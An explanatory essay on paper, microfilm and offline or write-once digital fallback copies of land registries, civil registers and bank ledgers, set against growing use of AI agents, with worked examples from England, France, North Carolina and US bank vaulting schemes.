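# Paper and offline fallback copies of land registries, civil registers and bank ledgers in the age of AI agents

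## How land registries, civil registers and bank ledgers keep a record, and how it can be corrupted

A register is an official list of rights or facts that other people may rely on. Land registries keep registers of who owns each parcel of land and who else has a claim on it, such as a mortgage lender. Civil registration offices keep registers of births, marriages and deaths. Bank ledgers are private, but people rely on them in much the same way, because for most customers the money in an account is only an entry in the ledger. Clerks once kept all of these records on paper. Most institutions now keep them in databases, which ordinary software and a growing number of AI agents can read and change. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, including tools that can change data.

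A fallback copy is a second copy of a register that an institution keeps so that it can restore the register, check it, or go on using it when the main system fails. Almost every registry and bank has backups, but people disagree about whether they also need a copy that no networked system can reach. Some want paper or microfilm, and others want digital copies that are kept offline or on storage that nobody can overwrite for a set period. Others would put the effort into logs in which anyone can detect a change to an old entry. Still others think one well-guarded register, backed by a state promise to compensate victims, is safer than two records that may disagree.

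HM Land Registry, the government department that registers land in England and Wales, guarantees more than 27 million titles (a title is the registered ownership of a property), and about £1.66 trillion of lending depends on them.

An imaginary house sale shows how the three kinds of record fit together. Joan Pratt and her husband jointly owned a house in Leeds. He died last year, and she is selling it to Imran Aziz for £240,000, most of which a building society is lending him. The sale depends on the land register, the ledgers of at least two banks, and the civil register, where the entry for her husband's death explains why Joan can sell alone.

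### Deeds recording and title registration

Countries record land ownership in two quite different ways, and the difference has a large effect on what a copy is worth.

Under deeds recording, which most American states use, the office files documents. If the house stood in Pennsylvania, Joan would sign a deed, Aziz would take it to the county recorder, and the recorder would index it and file a copy without ruling on whether Joan owned the house. Anyone who wants to know the owner has to infer it from the chain of title. The searcher starts with the deed to the Pratts, finds the deed by which their seller acquired the house, and continues back for some decades, looking for unpaid mortgages and other claims. A forged deed in the chain conveys nothing, even though the office filed it. If two people claim the house, a court decides. Recording mainly protects a buyer against others who deal with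 the same seller. Because the recorder does not guarantee ownership, buyers and lenders commonly take out private title insurance.

Under title registration, the office examines the application and enters the buyer's name, and the entry itself confers ownership. The best-known version is the Torrens system, which began in South Australia in 1858. England and Wales have their own system, in which section 58 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* (2002) makes the register conclusive. The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002) give the example of a person who is registered as owner through a forged transfer, in whom the legal estate still vests. A name in the register is not always enough, because the estate passes only when the parties have met every registration requirement that the Act sets for that kind of transaction. The rule is harsh, which is one reason for the title guarantee,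 a state's promise to compensate people who lose property through fraud or error in the register.

A copy of a deeds office's files is a copy of the evidence of who owns land. Some of that evidence is also held by owners and in the private archives of title insurers, so a patient searcher could rebuild a good deal of it. Under title registration, the old deeds no longer settle who owns what. The register is the authoritative record, meaning the copy that the law treats as correct when copies disagree, and if it disappears, the replacement has to come from a copy of the register itself. Many partial copies exist. HM Land Registry issued 19.5 million official copies of entries and documents in 2025-26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), but these cover single titles on different dates and are spread across the files of thousands of firms.

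### Civil registers and the double-entry ledger

A civil register records events that other people report. A relative or a hospital reports a birth or a death, usually with a medical certificate, and the registrar makes an entry and issues certified copies. The entry doesn't determine whether the event happened, but pension funds, banks and land registries act on these copies, so a wrong entry can do harm far beyond the office that made it. HM Land Registry has fully automated some of its simpler applications, and its *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) gives the removal of a deceased owner's name as an example. A wrong death record could therefore lead to a changed land title without a caseworker considering it.

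Entries in a civil register rarely change after a registrar makes them, except for corrections. An old copy lacks newer entries, but most of what it contains is still right.

Bank balances, by contrast, change all day. But bank ledgers have a protection the other two records lack. In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction goes into the books twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits always equal total credits. When money moves between banks, each bank makes its own pair of entries. Suppose the building society has paid its loan into Aziz's account and he pays Joan directly (in practice solicitors would stand in between). His bank then owes him less and has less on deposit at the central bank, while Joan's bank owes her more and has more on deposit there.

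| Ledger | Debit of £240,000 | Credit of £240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz's bank | Aziz's deposit | Its balance at the central bank |
| Central bank | Account of Aziz's bank | Account of Joan's bank |
| Joan's bank | Its balance at the central bank | Joan's deposit |

A thief who raises only one balance in one of these ledgers puts the books out of balance. A second, matching change keeps them balanced, but if either change alters the bank's record of its balance at the central bank, that record will no longer agree with the central bank's figure. Banks routinely compare two records of the same facts and resolve the differences, which is called reconciliation. This misses a thief who moves £240,000 from Joan's account to a stranger's account at the same bank, because every total stays the same and only Joan's own statements contradict the new figures.

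No one holds a counterpart to a land register entry. The closest thing is the lender's own record of the mortgage.

### Four kinds of harm

Destruction is the loss of the register's data. In the week after Aziz moves in, an intruder wipes the registry's database and every backup connected to it, and the registry can no longer show that he or anyone else owns a house.

In an outage the data survive but nobody can use them. For example, if the registry's system is down on the day Aziz is buying a home, Aziz's solicitor cannot run the final search to confirm that nobody else has lodged a claim, and the building society will not release the loan. This holds up the sale even if the system comes back the next morning with nothing missing.

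Silent alteration is a change to stored records that bypasses the proper procedure and goes unnoticed at the time. Two years after the sale, someone with a stolen administrator's password deletes the building society's mortgage from the title. There is no application on file, but the entry looks normal and the house now appears to be free of debt.

A false entry goes through the proper procedure with the help of forged documents, a false identity or a corrupt official. Suppose that before Joan sells her house, a woman with a forged passport poses as her and sells it to an unsuspecting buyer. The paperwork looks in order, so the registry registers the buyer, who then holds the legal estate under section 58 of the Land Registration Act 2002. This is an ordinary crime. In 2025-26, HM Land Registry cancelled suspected fraudulent applications against property worth about £60 million.

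These categories can overlap. Ransomware, which scrambles data until the victim pays, causes an outage that becomes destruction if the victim never gets the key. An honest clerical error resembles a false entry because it also goes through the proper procedure. The most important distinction is between silent alteration and false entry, and the application files are the place to check which has occurred. After a silent alteration, the register disagrees with its application files and with any earlier copy, and no application explains the difference. After a false entry, the register matches its application files because the office carried out a fraudulent instruction, and every later copy names the wrong owner. The legal status of a name that an intruder typed directly into a title registry's database is harder to determine than that of a forged transfer, because nobody with the power to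 make an entry made it.

### Three jobs for a fallback copy

A fallback copy can restore data after a loss, prove what the register contained on a past date, or keep the office working during an outage. A copy that does one of these doesn't necessarily do the others, though people often talk about "having a backup" as if it did.

A copy used to restore a record has to be complete, recent, and in a form that a computer can load without months of typing. Copies go out of date quickly. HM Land Registry receives about 18,000 requests every working day to change the register or create a title, so a month-old copy would lack about 380,000 of them, which the registry would have to find and process again. The register holds 27 million titles, and the registry made 4.2 million updates to existing titles in 2025-26, so a year-old copy could be wrong about as many as one title in six.

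A copy's age does not weaken it as proof and may even help. An outsider must have good reason to believe that nobody has altered the copy since its date, based on who has kept it or on a technical guarantee. The law must also give the copy weight, because otherwise a copy that contradicts the authoritative record would not settle the dispute.

To keep working through an outage, staff must be able to look up records within minutes while the main system is off, and they need a way to note down new business until it returns.

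Four kinds of copy would have different strengths and weaknesses for the Leeds house. A live mirror in a second data centre works well in an outage, and Aziz's solicitor gets the search result after a short delay. But the mirror repeats the deletion of the mortgage within seconds, and an intruder with the right password may be able to wipe both sites. A monthly tape in a vault survives the wiping and still has the mortgage on it, but it can't give the solicitor an answer by noon on the day of the sale. A printout in the registry's basement would let a clerk find Joan's title with the power off, and it makes decent evidence, but restoring 27 million titles from it means scanning or retyping them all. The fourth kind is a list of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. If kept securely, the list could prove that somebody had tampered with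 Aziz's title, but nobody could recover the title from it, because a hash does not contain the data.

None of these would have stopped the woman with the forged passport. A copy from before the fraud shows that Joan used to own the house, but the dispute is over whether she sold it.

### How much software already writes

In HM Land Registry's *Fast, efficient, resilient land registration* (2023), a former property lawyer on its staff argues that a machine can decide whether to register a transaction because, once the facts are right, the decision is routine in most cases. The registry now makes about 1 million updates a year almost instantly, roughly a fifth of the 4.6 million change applications it processed in 2025-26. Its business plan (HM Land Registry, 2026) commits it to automating residential mortgage applications during 2026/27 and trying out a fully digital remortgage. Under its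 longer-term strategy, it aims to automate many simple requests by 2030, including straightforward sales of registered property, and almost all of them by 2035, with near-instant results. AI is meant to drive much of this. The 2035 targets mention experts, who provide quality assurance and make decisions, alongside complex cases, and a sale like Joan's is simple. For now, the registry's annual report describes AI mostly in supporting work, such as an assistant that helps staff find answers in their guidance, and a tool that has read more than 10 million images for the separate register of local land charges (planning conditions, tree preservation orders and so on). The registry is held back partly because most of its information is still text that software cannot easily interpret, some of it in PDF files that the strategy calls "electronic paper".

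Dubai's land department launched a platform for property developers in September 2026 on which AI reads identity cards, passports and sales contracts and fills in the fields. Transactions that comply with the business rules are then eligible for approval on submission, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Land Department launches initial registration to boost real estate efficiency*. Data the AI reads from a passport can thus reach the register without anyone retyping it. The announcement, a government press release, gives no error rate.

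BNY, a bank that moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, has given AI agents their own logins. In October 2025 it had more than 100 "digital employees", each of which can be several agents working with partial or full autonomy, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). By 2026 it had nearly 140, according to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a flattering account from one of the bank's suppliers. One digital employee repairs cross-border payments. It reads the vendor's address, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment to a human reviewer. A check that took five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds. The agent has write access, but a person handles the last step. Other digital employees work on reconciliation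 under human managers, so AI now helps run the comparison that should expose a wrong entry.

Goldman Sachs also plans to use Anthropic's Claude model in trade accounting, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Banks are much less willing to give access to outside agents. In one week in October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said outside AI agents could not move customers' money, though authorised connections could still read balances. Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

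## The case for keeping paper and microfilm copies

Supporters of paper and microfilm point out that people can read both without a computer. Microfilm is photographic film that holds tiny images of pages, so a reader needs only a lens and a light. The State Archives of North Carolina tells public offices in *Preservation Duplicates and Backup Files* that paper and film work without hardware, software, technical expertise "and even electricity".

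Paper records are also out of reach of anyone outside the building. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password could delete the mortgage on the Leeds house from another continent, and perhaps ten thousand others the same night. To do that to a paper register, the intruder would have to enter the building, find each page and change it by hand, then do the same to every other copy. Scraped paper or mismatched ink may reveal the change afterwards. The argument for paper requires only that forging it in bulk be slow and likely to get someone caught.

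The case for paper and microfilm is stronger if two institutions each hold a copy, because a corrupt official in one cannot quietly change both copies. France has kept its civil registers this way for more than two centuries, and its experience shows how the arrangement works and deteriorates over time.

### How the French duplicate registers work

The French Civil Code of 1803 required each commune, or municipality, to keep its registers of births, marriages and deaths in duplicate. Under article 43, which Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces, the registrar closed the registers at the end of each year. Within a month, one copy went to the commune's archives and the other to the court registry. The justice ministry described the same routine in 2013, in its reply to *Question écrite n° 4016*, a written question from a deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

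In an invented example, Marc Martin goes to the town hall in Dijon to report the birth of his daughter, Louise. The registrar draws up the formal record of the birth, called an act, in two copies on numbered sheets. The registrar may write it on a computer, but must read it to the father, invite him to check it himself, and then sign it by hand.

La Vie communale's *Etablissement des actes de l'état civil*, a guide for town halls, describes several rules that make later changes to a civil register easy to see. The registrar fills every blank space with strokes so that nobody can add words after the record is signed. The registrar also writes the date and time of a birth in words, which are harder to alter than figures. Scraping, washing and correction fluid are banned. To remove a wrong word before signing, the registrar strikes it out, writes in the margin how many words are void, and has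 everyone who signs the record approve that note. Even a spoiled page stays in the register, so a missing page number is a sign that something is wrong.

At the end of the year, one copy of a French civil register stays in the town hall and the other goes to the court. Supporting papers, such as medical certificates, go with the court's copy, and the court keeps them for 50 years, according to SIAF's *Attributions du maire en tant qu'agent de l'État* (2014), guidance from the French state archives service. The court's copy therefore comes with some of the evidence behind its entries, which a copy of a database alone would lack.

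Registrars then add notes to the act for the rest of Louise's life. If she marries in Nantes, the registrar there notifies Dijon, where a colleague enters the marriage in the margin of her birth act. Registrars leave about half a page for these notes, which also record any divorce or change of name and, eventually, her death. To keep the two copies identical, a court clerk has to repeat each note in the second register. Mainland courts had that duty until 1989.

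### How the second copy fell behind

By then many courts were struggling. Pierre Méhaignerie, a deputy, complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 10387* that the staff of the Paris court registry had fallen from 560 to 500 in a year, and that 90,712 notes were still waiting at the end of 1988. He said four-fifths of the country's 175 courts of this kind could no longer keep up. The ministry replied that most courts did the work regularly but that a significant number managed it only with difficulty. Parliament ended the duty for mainland courts from 1 January 1989, but overseas courts kept it.

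The ministry gave another reason in its reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 14700*. The court copy had protected against loss and let clerks check the identity of people who asked for their criminal records. A computerised national criminal record had taken over the identity checks, so the clerks no longer needed an up-to-date register for their daily work. The ministry still called it imperative to keep a second original in a separate place, in case of loss, theft, destruction or wear. Courts would file the notices of new events by commune, so that someone could reconstruct the town hall's register from them if necessary.

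Jean Tiberi, the deputy who had asked the question, saw a more ordinary problem, which was that town hall registers wear out because staff handle them constantly to issue certificates. Until then, a town hall with a damaged page could turn to the court's copy, but a copy without the later notes could not replace that page.

The fallback has weakened further since. The justice and culture ministries decided in 2009 that courts should keep the notices for five years, and SIAF told mayors that the town hall now held the only complete copy. In 2012 another deputy, Marie-Jo Zimmermann, complained that many courts were storing the notices in heaps. In 1989 the ministry could say that the courts had everything they needed for a reconstruction, but with notices kept for only five years, that is true only for recent events. If fire destroyed Dijon's registers, the court's copy would show Louise's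 birth and possibly nothing after it. Her marriage would still be in Nantes's own register, but someone would have to know where she married to find it. Keeping the two copies in separate buildings does not always protect them either. The fires of 1871 destroyed both sets of the older Paris registers.

If a forger changes Louise's date of birth at the town hall, the court's copy will still show the original date. But once the court has discarded its notices, it may have nothing that contradicts a false divorce added in the margin of the town hall's copy.

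The clerks' extra work provided a safeguard that almost nobody used from day to day, so it was easy to cut. A second register printed today would also be easy to cut unless it had some routine use.

### What France accepted instead of a second paper copy

In 2016 the French parliament allowed communes to stop making the second copy of their civil registers if their computer systems met certain conditions. The exemption took effect on 1 November 2017, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire du 26 juillet 2017* (2017), which added that detailed technical orders were still to come. In a written reply to the Assemblée nationale after the final vote there in October 2016, the government said communes had to show, to qualify, that they stored their civil records data electronically under reinforced security. Communes could choose whether to take the exemption, because ministers feared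 that imposing it would hurt the smallest ones.

The reform left the first copy of civil records alone, and registrars still draw up acts on paper under article 40 of the Civil Code. Mendes (2024), in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux du rapporteur*, a report to parliament on the foreign ministry's civil records, explained that an act has the special standing of an authentic document because of that paper. An electronic act has legal value but lacks this standing. One deputy objected in the Assemblée nationale that a hacker might now create a civil identity from nothing. The objection is fair, but an invented person in an exempt commune's database would have no signed sheet in the town hall, so the fraud would fail if somebody looked for one.

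The foreign ministry, which holds about 16 million acts for people born abroad or naturalised as French, is also exempt from keeping a second copy, and it is going further. Since 2019 it has been working on a register that would be electronic from the start, and its officers created the first electronic acts in January 2024. The rules require the ministry to guarantee that nobody can alter these acts. When Mendes reported, a bill proposed to extend the trial until July 2027, with half of the extra time for assessing the risks. *Amendement n° CL3* (Seitlinger, Ray and colleagues, 2024) proposed to make the ministry keep two copies of the electronic register, but none of its sponsors moved it in committee.

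France has thus kept the paper original for most people but dropped the requirement for a second one, commune by commune. The justice ministry presented this as modernisation, and it may be a reasonable trade where a commune's electronic storage is good. Still, the exemption replaces a copy that no network can reach with one whose safety depends on the commune's computer security.

### What archivists put on paper and film

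North Carolina government offices may create and store records digitally, but for some records they must also make a copy that people can read without a machine. State law requires preservation duplicates to be "durable, accurate, complete and clear". The State Archives of North Carolina applies the human-readable requirement to records that must be kept permanently and that have certain characteristics, such as affecting many people, mattering over a long period, documenting citizenship or being open to routine public inspection. These include land deeds, wills, the minutes of governing bodies, and records of marriages, divorces and adoptions.

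Only paper and microfilm count as fallback copies. Film also has a legal advantage, because under a state statute on photographic copies it can replace the original record. A copy that is inadmissible in court would be much less useful in a dispute over a house. The archivists consider storage conditions close to those of a normal office acceptable, with an ordinary lock and key for security, and they point to international standards for making, using and storing film. In France, mayors must also keep the registers under lock and key, and the paper stays in use for 100 years before it goes to the archives.

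A microfilm copy's completeness and clarity matter as much as its durability. If the operator skips a page or photographs it out of focus, and the original later burns, that page is lost.

The archivists do not count computer backups as preservation copies. An office makes a backup to get its system running again after an accident, and later destroys it. The files may have no index and may not follow the order of the original records. The archivists judge a backup system partly by how long an office can still reverse a change. Suppose the Leeds registry kept its backups for 90 days, and the building society noticed after two years that its mortgage had vanished. The mortgage would be missing from every surviving backup, but a film made before the deletion would still show it.

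This is probably the best argument in the archivists' guidance, but it applies to old copies of any kind. A digital tape stored in a vault for three years would also show the mortgage. Film has the advantage that somebody could read it in fifty years without having kept the right tape drive and software.

Paper and microfilm copies work poorly for bank ledgers because balances change all day. A bank that printed its closing balances every evening would have decent evidence of what it owed each customer at that hour, but it would still need a record of every later payment to work out what it owed them the next afternoon.

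### Printing a database that is already wrong

One objection is that a printed copy of a corrupted database preserves the corruption. It may make matters worse, since people tend to trust a bound volume in a vault.

Whether a paper copy can be used to check a database depends on where the paper comes from. Louise's father heard her birth act read and could check it, and the registrar signed it on the day, so it is more than a printout of the commune's database. If an intruder changes the database a year later, the signed sheet stays as it was. Similarly, a film of a North Carolina deed is an image of a document that somebody brought to the office, and a later change to the county's index does not alter it. In both cases, the paper or film can show that the database is wrong.

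The French system has a weak point because registrars can compose acts on a computer. If the software puts the wrong name into the form, the same wrong name appears on both copies, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. The only safeguard is that the registrar and the father read the text before they sign, and most of that protection is lost if a tired registrar trusts the screen.

Title registration is harder to protect with paper copies. In England and Wales the register is a database, so a paper version would have to be a printout of it. If an intruder deletes a building society's mortgage in March and the registry prints the register in June, the mortgage will be missing from that printout but present in the one from the previous June. A registry that keeps only its latest printout would therefore have no paper record of the mortgage, but one that keeps the old printouts can compare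 them and check that an application accounts for each difference. With millions of updates a year, staff could not do this by hand for the whole register, but they could do it for a single title once somebody had a reason to dispute it.

A registry could get closer to the French arrangement by printing each new entry immediately and having an officer check the sheet against the application before signing it. Signing each of HM Land Registry's near-instant updates would slow them down and remove much of the benefit of automating them, and supporters of paper would have to accept that delay as part of the protection. People who want near-instant registration will probably look for a different kind of copy.

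### Who makes the case today

Most of the recent arguments followed the July 2026 cyberattack that took Romania's national land registry offline for days (The Record, *Romania races to restore land registry after cyberattack disrupts property market*). Hardly anyone in the current debate is asking for paper registers outright.

In Britain the loudest response came from the Conveyancing Task Force, formed after a government consultation on home buying, according to Today's Conveyancer's *Newly formed taskforce calls for 'balance between reform and resilience'*. (Conveyancers are the lawyers who handle property sales.) In a statement published in full by Property Industry Eye, the group said over-centralised digital registries were becoming prime targets for international criminals, and blamed "uncritical digitalisation driven by powerful commercial interests". It called on ministers to reconsider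 the principles behind their home-buying reforms but did not call for printed copies of registers.

The group's members also have their own interests, because the reforms would make them work through digital platforms. They object that the firms selling those platforms pass the cost of a cyberattack on to lawyers and the public. That is a reasonable complaint about contracts, but it has little to do with whether a registry needs a paper copy. The Romanian case is also weaker support than the statement implies, because the authorities said that the core ownership and mortgage databases had survived. The immediate problem was that notaries could not check titles or register mortgages. A paper register in Bucharest would have given limited help to a notary in Cluj unless local offices had also kept paper copies.

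Some American title professionals have made an argument close to the one for local copies. In a 2026 column for October Research, a publisher that covers the title industry, Mary Schuster argued that American land records have "no master switch" because thousands of county offices keep them separately. Ransomware can devastate one county while closings continue in the next. Schuster added that the system grew up for reasons of government rather than security, and that she was not arguing against modernisation. Mississippi's title association, LTAMS, went a little further in *When Being Offline Is a Feature*, remarking that the absence of many of the state's counties from the internet had turned out to be a benefit.

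Both arguments are about spreading records out, not putting them on paper. A county whose records are not available online may still keep them on an office computer connected to email, where ransomware can reach them. Spreading records out limits how many people one attack can hurt, but it doesn't help the owners in the county that is attacked, who still need a separate copy.

The advice that people cite most often in favour of paper comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In 2025 it recommended that organisations keep their contingency plans on paper or offline, according to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. The centre had counted 204 nationally significant attacks that year, up from 89 the year before. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said organisations needed a plan to "continue to operate without their IT". The plans should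 cover such things as how staff will reach each other without work email. This advice does not directly support printing a land register, because it concerns plans rather than records.

The guidance does bear on outages. A land registry that followed it would have printed phone lists, instructions and forms on which staff could note the order in which new applications arrived. On the day of Imran Aziz's purchase, his solicitor could at least have learned whom to call, but could not have run the final search, which needs the register itself. In July 2026 the NCSC published further guidance on recovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* reports that it urges organisations to rehearse their plans, including by rebuilding systems from backups. A registry that tried this with its network switched off would soon find out which records its staff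 could not do without, and those would be the first worth copying to paper.

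## The case for offline and write-once digital copies

People who favour offline digital copies want paper's isolation without the retyping. Nobody can change a tape cartridge on a vault shelf without going to the vault, but a computer can load it, so a registry that had lost all its other records might be searching its titles again within days. Supporters assume that intruders will sometimes get in. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told the chief executives of the large banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) that a prudent approach "assumes that perimeter defences will be breached". On that assumption, an institution needs at least one copy that an intruder with every password cannot reach.

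An air-gapped copy is a digital copy with no network connection to the systems it protects. Write-once storage usually stays connected, but nobody can change or delete the data on it for a set period, even with the passwords. An institution can use both.

### Replicas, backups and archives

A replica is a live copy of the main database, such as a mirror in a second data centre. After a fire, staff can switch to the replica and lose almost nothing, but a malicious deletion reaches it within seconds. A registry can delay the replica by a few hours, which gives staff that long to notice a deletion and stop it from being copied.

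A backup holds a whole system as it stood at one moment, so an office can use it to restore data deleted later. Reading it requires roughly the same version of the backup software, a drive that takes the tape, and machines similar to the originals, according to *Backup systems*, State Records NSW's guidance for public offices in New South Wales. These are easy to find for a year or two, but after three to five years getting them becomes expensive or difficult, and the tapes themselves deteriorate.

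An archive holds records in a form that people can search and read without rebuilding the old system. For a land registry, that could be an export of every title into a plain, documented file format. A registry that wants to show in 2046 what a title contained in 2026 has to make this export and copy it onto new media every few years, because a 2026 backup tape alone won't be enough. This is less dependable than microfilm, since somebody has to keep making the copies.

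### The 3-2-1 rule and its gap

The usual starting point is the 3-2-1 rule, under which an office keeps three copies of its important files, on two different types of storage, with one copy off-site. *Back Up Government Data*, advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA to state and local governments, calls the rule a trusted guideline. The extra copies protect against a failed disk, the second type of storage against a fault that affects one type, and the off-site copy against fire and flood.

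A registry could meet all three conditions and still lose everything to one stolen password. Suppose it has the live database, a nightly copy on a disk in the same building, and another in a cloud store. If one administrator's login gives access to all three, an intruder who steals it can wipe them in an afternoon, and so could a careless administrator or an AI agent using that login. CISA also recommends offline copies, but the rule doesn't require them.

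American and South Korean agencies went further in August 2026, after a ransomware group deleted a victim's backups at both its main and recovery data centres. They recommended backups that are offline, unalterable, physically separate and tested, according to Everywan's *They deleted the backups at both data centres*. Everywan, an IT company that sells recovery services, concludes that two sites which accept the same login are effectively one site. It acknowledges that this is its own reading, because the agencies did not say which login opened the recovery centre, but the reasoning holds either way.

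The remedy is to give the backup system its own administrator accounts. Many organisations instead let the backup server check logins against the same staff directory it backs up. An intruder who controls the directory then controls the backups, and once the directory is gone, staff may be unable to log in to restore it. To test this separation, Everywan suggests trying to delete a backup at the second site with the first site's login, which should fail. Having different people hold the two sets of accounts would be better still, because a bribed administrator could then damage only one side.

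### Taking a tape offline and bringing it back

The drive writes the register to a tape, an operator removes the tape and records its number and date, and a courier takes it to a vault. Until the operator ejects it, the tape is as exposed to intruders as any disk. An intruder who has been in the system for two months can corrupt each new tape as the drive writes it, but cannot alter the older ones in the vault. The registry therefore needs several tapes in rotation and should never keep them all in the building at once.

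An offline copy is exposed again when staff restore data from it. If they put their last good tape into a machine that the intruder still controls, they may lose that copy too. The copy may also contain the intruder's software, since a full backup of an infected system includes the infection. Staff should therefore restore the data on clean machines, on a separate network with no link to the live systems.

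A restore test follows the same steps as a real recovery, but on an ordinary day. Staff load a recent copy into the isolated network, count the titles, compare a sample with the live register and run a real search, timing the whole exercise. CISA wants offices to practise both full and partial restoration. Everywan says its last full drill took fourteen minutes. A national land registry should expect a drill to take much longer, and it won't know how long until it has run one.

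### Who can still get round write-once storage

Write-once storage blocks any command to change or delete a record until its lock expires. Some products have a softer mode, in which an administrator with a special permission can lift the lock early, and a strict mode, in which even the owner cannot. The strict mode also prevents an honest administrator from undoing a mistake, such as locking the wrong files for ten years.

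An intruder can get around even a strict lock. Everywan points out that an intruder can switch off future backup jobs, delete copies that are not yet locked, shorten the lock for later copies, or destroy the catalogue that shows where everything is, which can stretch a restoration from an afternoon to several days. If the lock lasts 180 days and an intruder stops the backup jobs in January, the locks on all existing copies will have expired by August, and the intruder can then delete them all. A good defence is an alarm on a separate system that goes off when an expected copy fails to arrive.

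The lock also doesn't stop anyone from physically destroying the disks. A tape in a distant vault is better protected against that, but write-once storage is quicker to restore from because its data are already online.

### How long to keep the copies

Suppose an intruder deletes the building society's mortgage from the Leeds title on 1 March, and the building society notices on 29 June, 120 days later. The registry makes a copy every night and keeps each one for 90 days. On 29 June its oldest copy dates from 31 March, a month after the deletion, so the mortgage is missing from every copy it has. Offline storage and strict locks would have made no difference, because the registry discarded the last good copy, from 28 February, when its 90 days ended in late May.

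The retention period therefore has to exceed the time to detection. It also has to cover the interval between copies. If the registry makes a copy only every 30 days, its last good copy could already be 30 days old when the intruder strikes, and 150 days old when the building society notices. To be safe:

retention period ≥ time to detection + interval between copies

CISA asks offices to be able to restore data from at least seven days back. That may be enough for ransomware, since the attackers announce themselves in order to get paid. It is far too short for silent alteration, because a lender might not look at a title until the borrower sells, which could be ten years later.

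A registry can avoid the waste of keeping every nightly copy for ten years by keeping nightly copies for 30 days, monthly copies for a year and yearly copies for ten years, which comes to 52 copies in all. With fewer copies, staff can date old changes less precisely. If somebody finds a deletion three years after it happened, the last good copy may be almost four years old, and staff will have to go through the applications since then to see whether one explains the change. That takes an hour for a single title. Old copies are useful for repairing a few titles but poorly suited to restoring the whole register, because a copy 120 days old would lack roughly 1.5 million requests.

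### Vaulting bank accounts in a common format

American banks have developed the idea furthest, through a nonprofit industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Each night a participating bank copies its critical customer account data into the scheme's standard format and stores it in its own vault or a service provider's, according to ICBA, a trade group for community banks. Cohesity, which sells storage for the vault, describes it as encrypted, unchangeable and completely separate from the bank's other systems. The bank also chooses a restoration platform in advance, which may be another financial institution or a service provider (Martin, 2022, *Thwarting Data Nightmares*). If the bank's own systems fail, the platform loads the vaulted data and gives customers access to their money while the bank rebuilds. Independent auditors check a bank's safeguards against the scheme's standard, according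 to the American Bankers Association.

The common format matters most here, because a bank can make little use of an ordinary backup from a bank that runs different software. Old backup tapes are hard to read for the same reason. Sheltered Harbor's members have agreed beforehand on how to record an account, so another bank's computers can load it.

If an Ohio credit union's systems and backups went down at three on a Wednesday afternoon, the offline copy in its vault would still have Tuesday night's balances. The copy would not include rent a customer paid on Wednesday morning, but the landlord's bank would have recorded the other half of the payment, so somebody could add it back. A payment to a neighbour at the same credit union would be harder to restore, because both halves were in the ledger that went down. For most customers, slightly wrong balances on Thursday would still be much better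 than no account at all.

According to Martin, nobody had needed to open a vault by the end of 2022. Cohesity's manual describes serving customers again within hours, which is best read as a design goal.

A vault also preserves any errors in the data the bank stores there. CMORG, a British group that works on the financial sector's resilience, considers data integrity checks a core requirement for vaults, according to Elastio's *CMORG*, a post by a vendor in this market. Such checks can catch scrambled files or totals that don't balance. Like reconciliation, they would probably miss a theft that moves money between two accounts at the same bank.

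### What financial rules ask for

Article 12 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets backup rules for banks and other financial firms. A firm that restores backup data using its own systems must use systems physically and logically separate from the source systems, and must then check the data, including by reconciliation. Each firm sets the frequency of its backups according to how critical the data are, and the article does not require an offline copy.

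The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) long required stockbrokers to keep their electronic records on write-once storage. Its rule 17a-4 now also allows a system with a complete audit trail, a time-stamped history of changes and deletions from which staff can recreate the original record. Either option helps an examiner see what a broker's books used to contain, but neither is a plan for getting a wiped ledger running again. An audit trail can be trusted only as far as the people able to edit it, and one kept on the same server as the ledger would be lost if that server were wiped.

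In 2026 financial supervisors began to connect recovery with frontier AI, the most capable models, because these can find software flaws and write working attacks very quickly. In April *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Canadian banking supervisor OSFI, suggested backup and recovery "tested under realistic scenarios". In May Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury said that firms should be able to recover quickly, and referred them to practices that British regulators had published the previous October. Those practices include restoring critical data from unalterable backups, rebuilding core systems and using a segregated facility, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

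In a July letter, Buch asked large banks for an action plan by 31 October. The urgent items are patching, monitoring and checking suppliers, while tested backup and restoration are among the longer-term structural measures. That order is understandable when flaws are turning up so fast, but it is a little odd given the letter's assumption that the defences will fail.

Later that month the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial supervisors, came closest to asking for separation. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) suggests that firms ensure backups "are not exposed to the same risks as primary systems", but this appears in an annex of examples that creates no new requirements. Neither this statement nor Buch's letter specifies how long banks should keep a copy.

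Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body that monitors the financial system, wrote to the G20's finance ministers in August. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026), he wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means starting with empty machines and trusting nothing that was running before. He also asked firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once. This could be a problem for vaulting, because a restoration platform that can take on one failed bank may not cope with ten in the same week.

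### Finland's reserve accounts

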